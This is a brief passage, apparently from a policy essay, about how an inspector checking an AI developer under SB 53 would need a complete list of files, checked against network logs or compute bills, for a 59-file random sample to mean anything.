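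The calculation also assumes that the inspector chooses from a complete list. If the company picks the 59 files, the result means very little. Even an honest company can supply an incomplete list, as Anthropic's missing transcripts show. The inspector therefore needs a way to check the list against other evidence, such as network logs or bills for computing time. SB 53 does not give the state a list of a developer's closed issues or the records needed to check that the list is complete.
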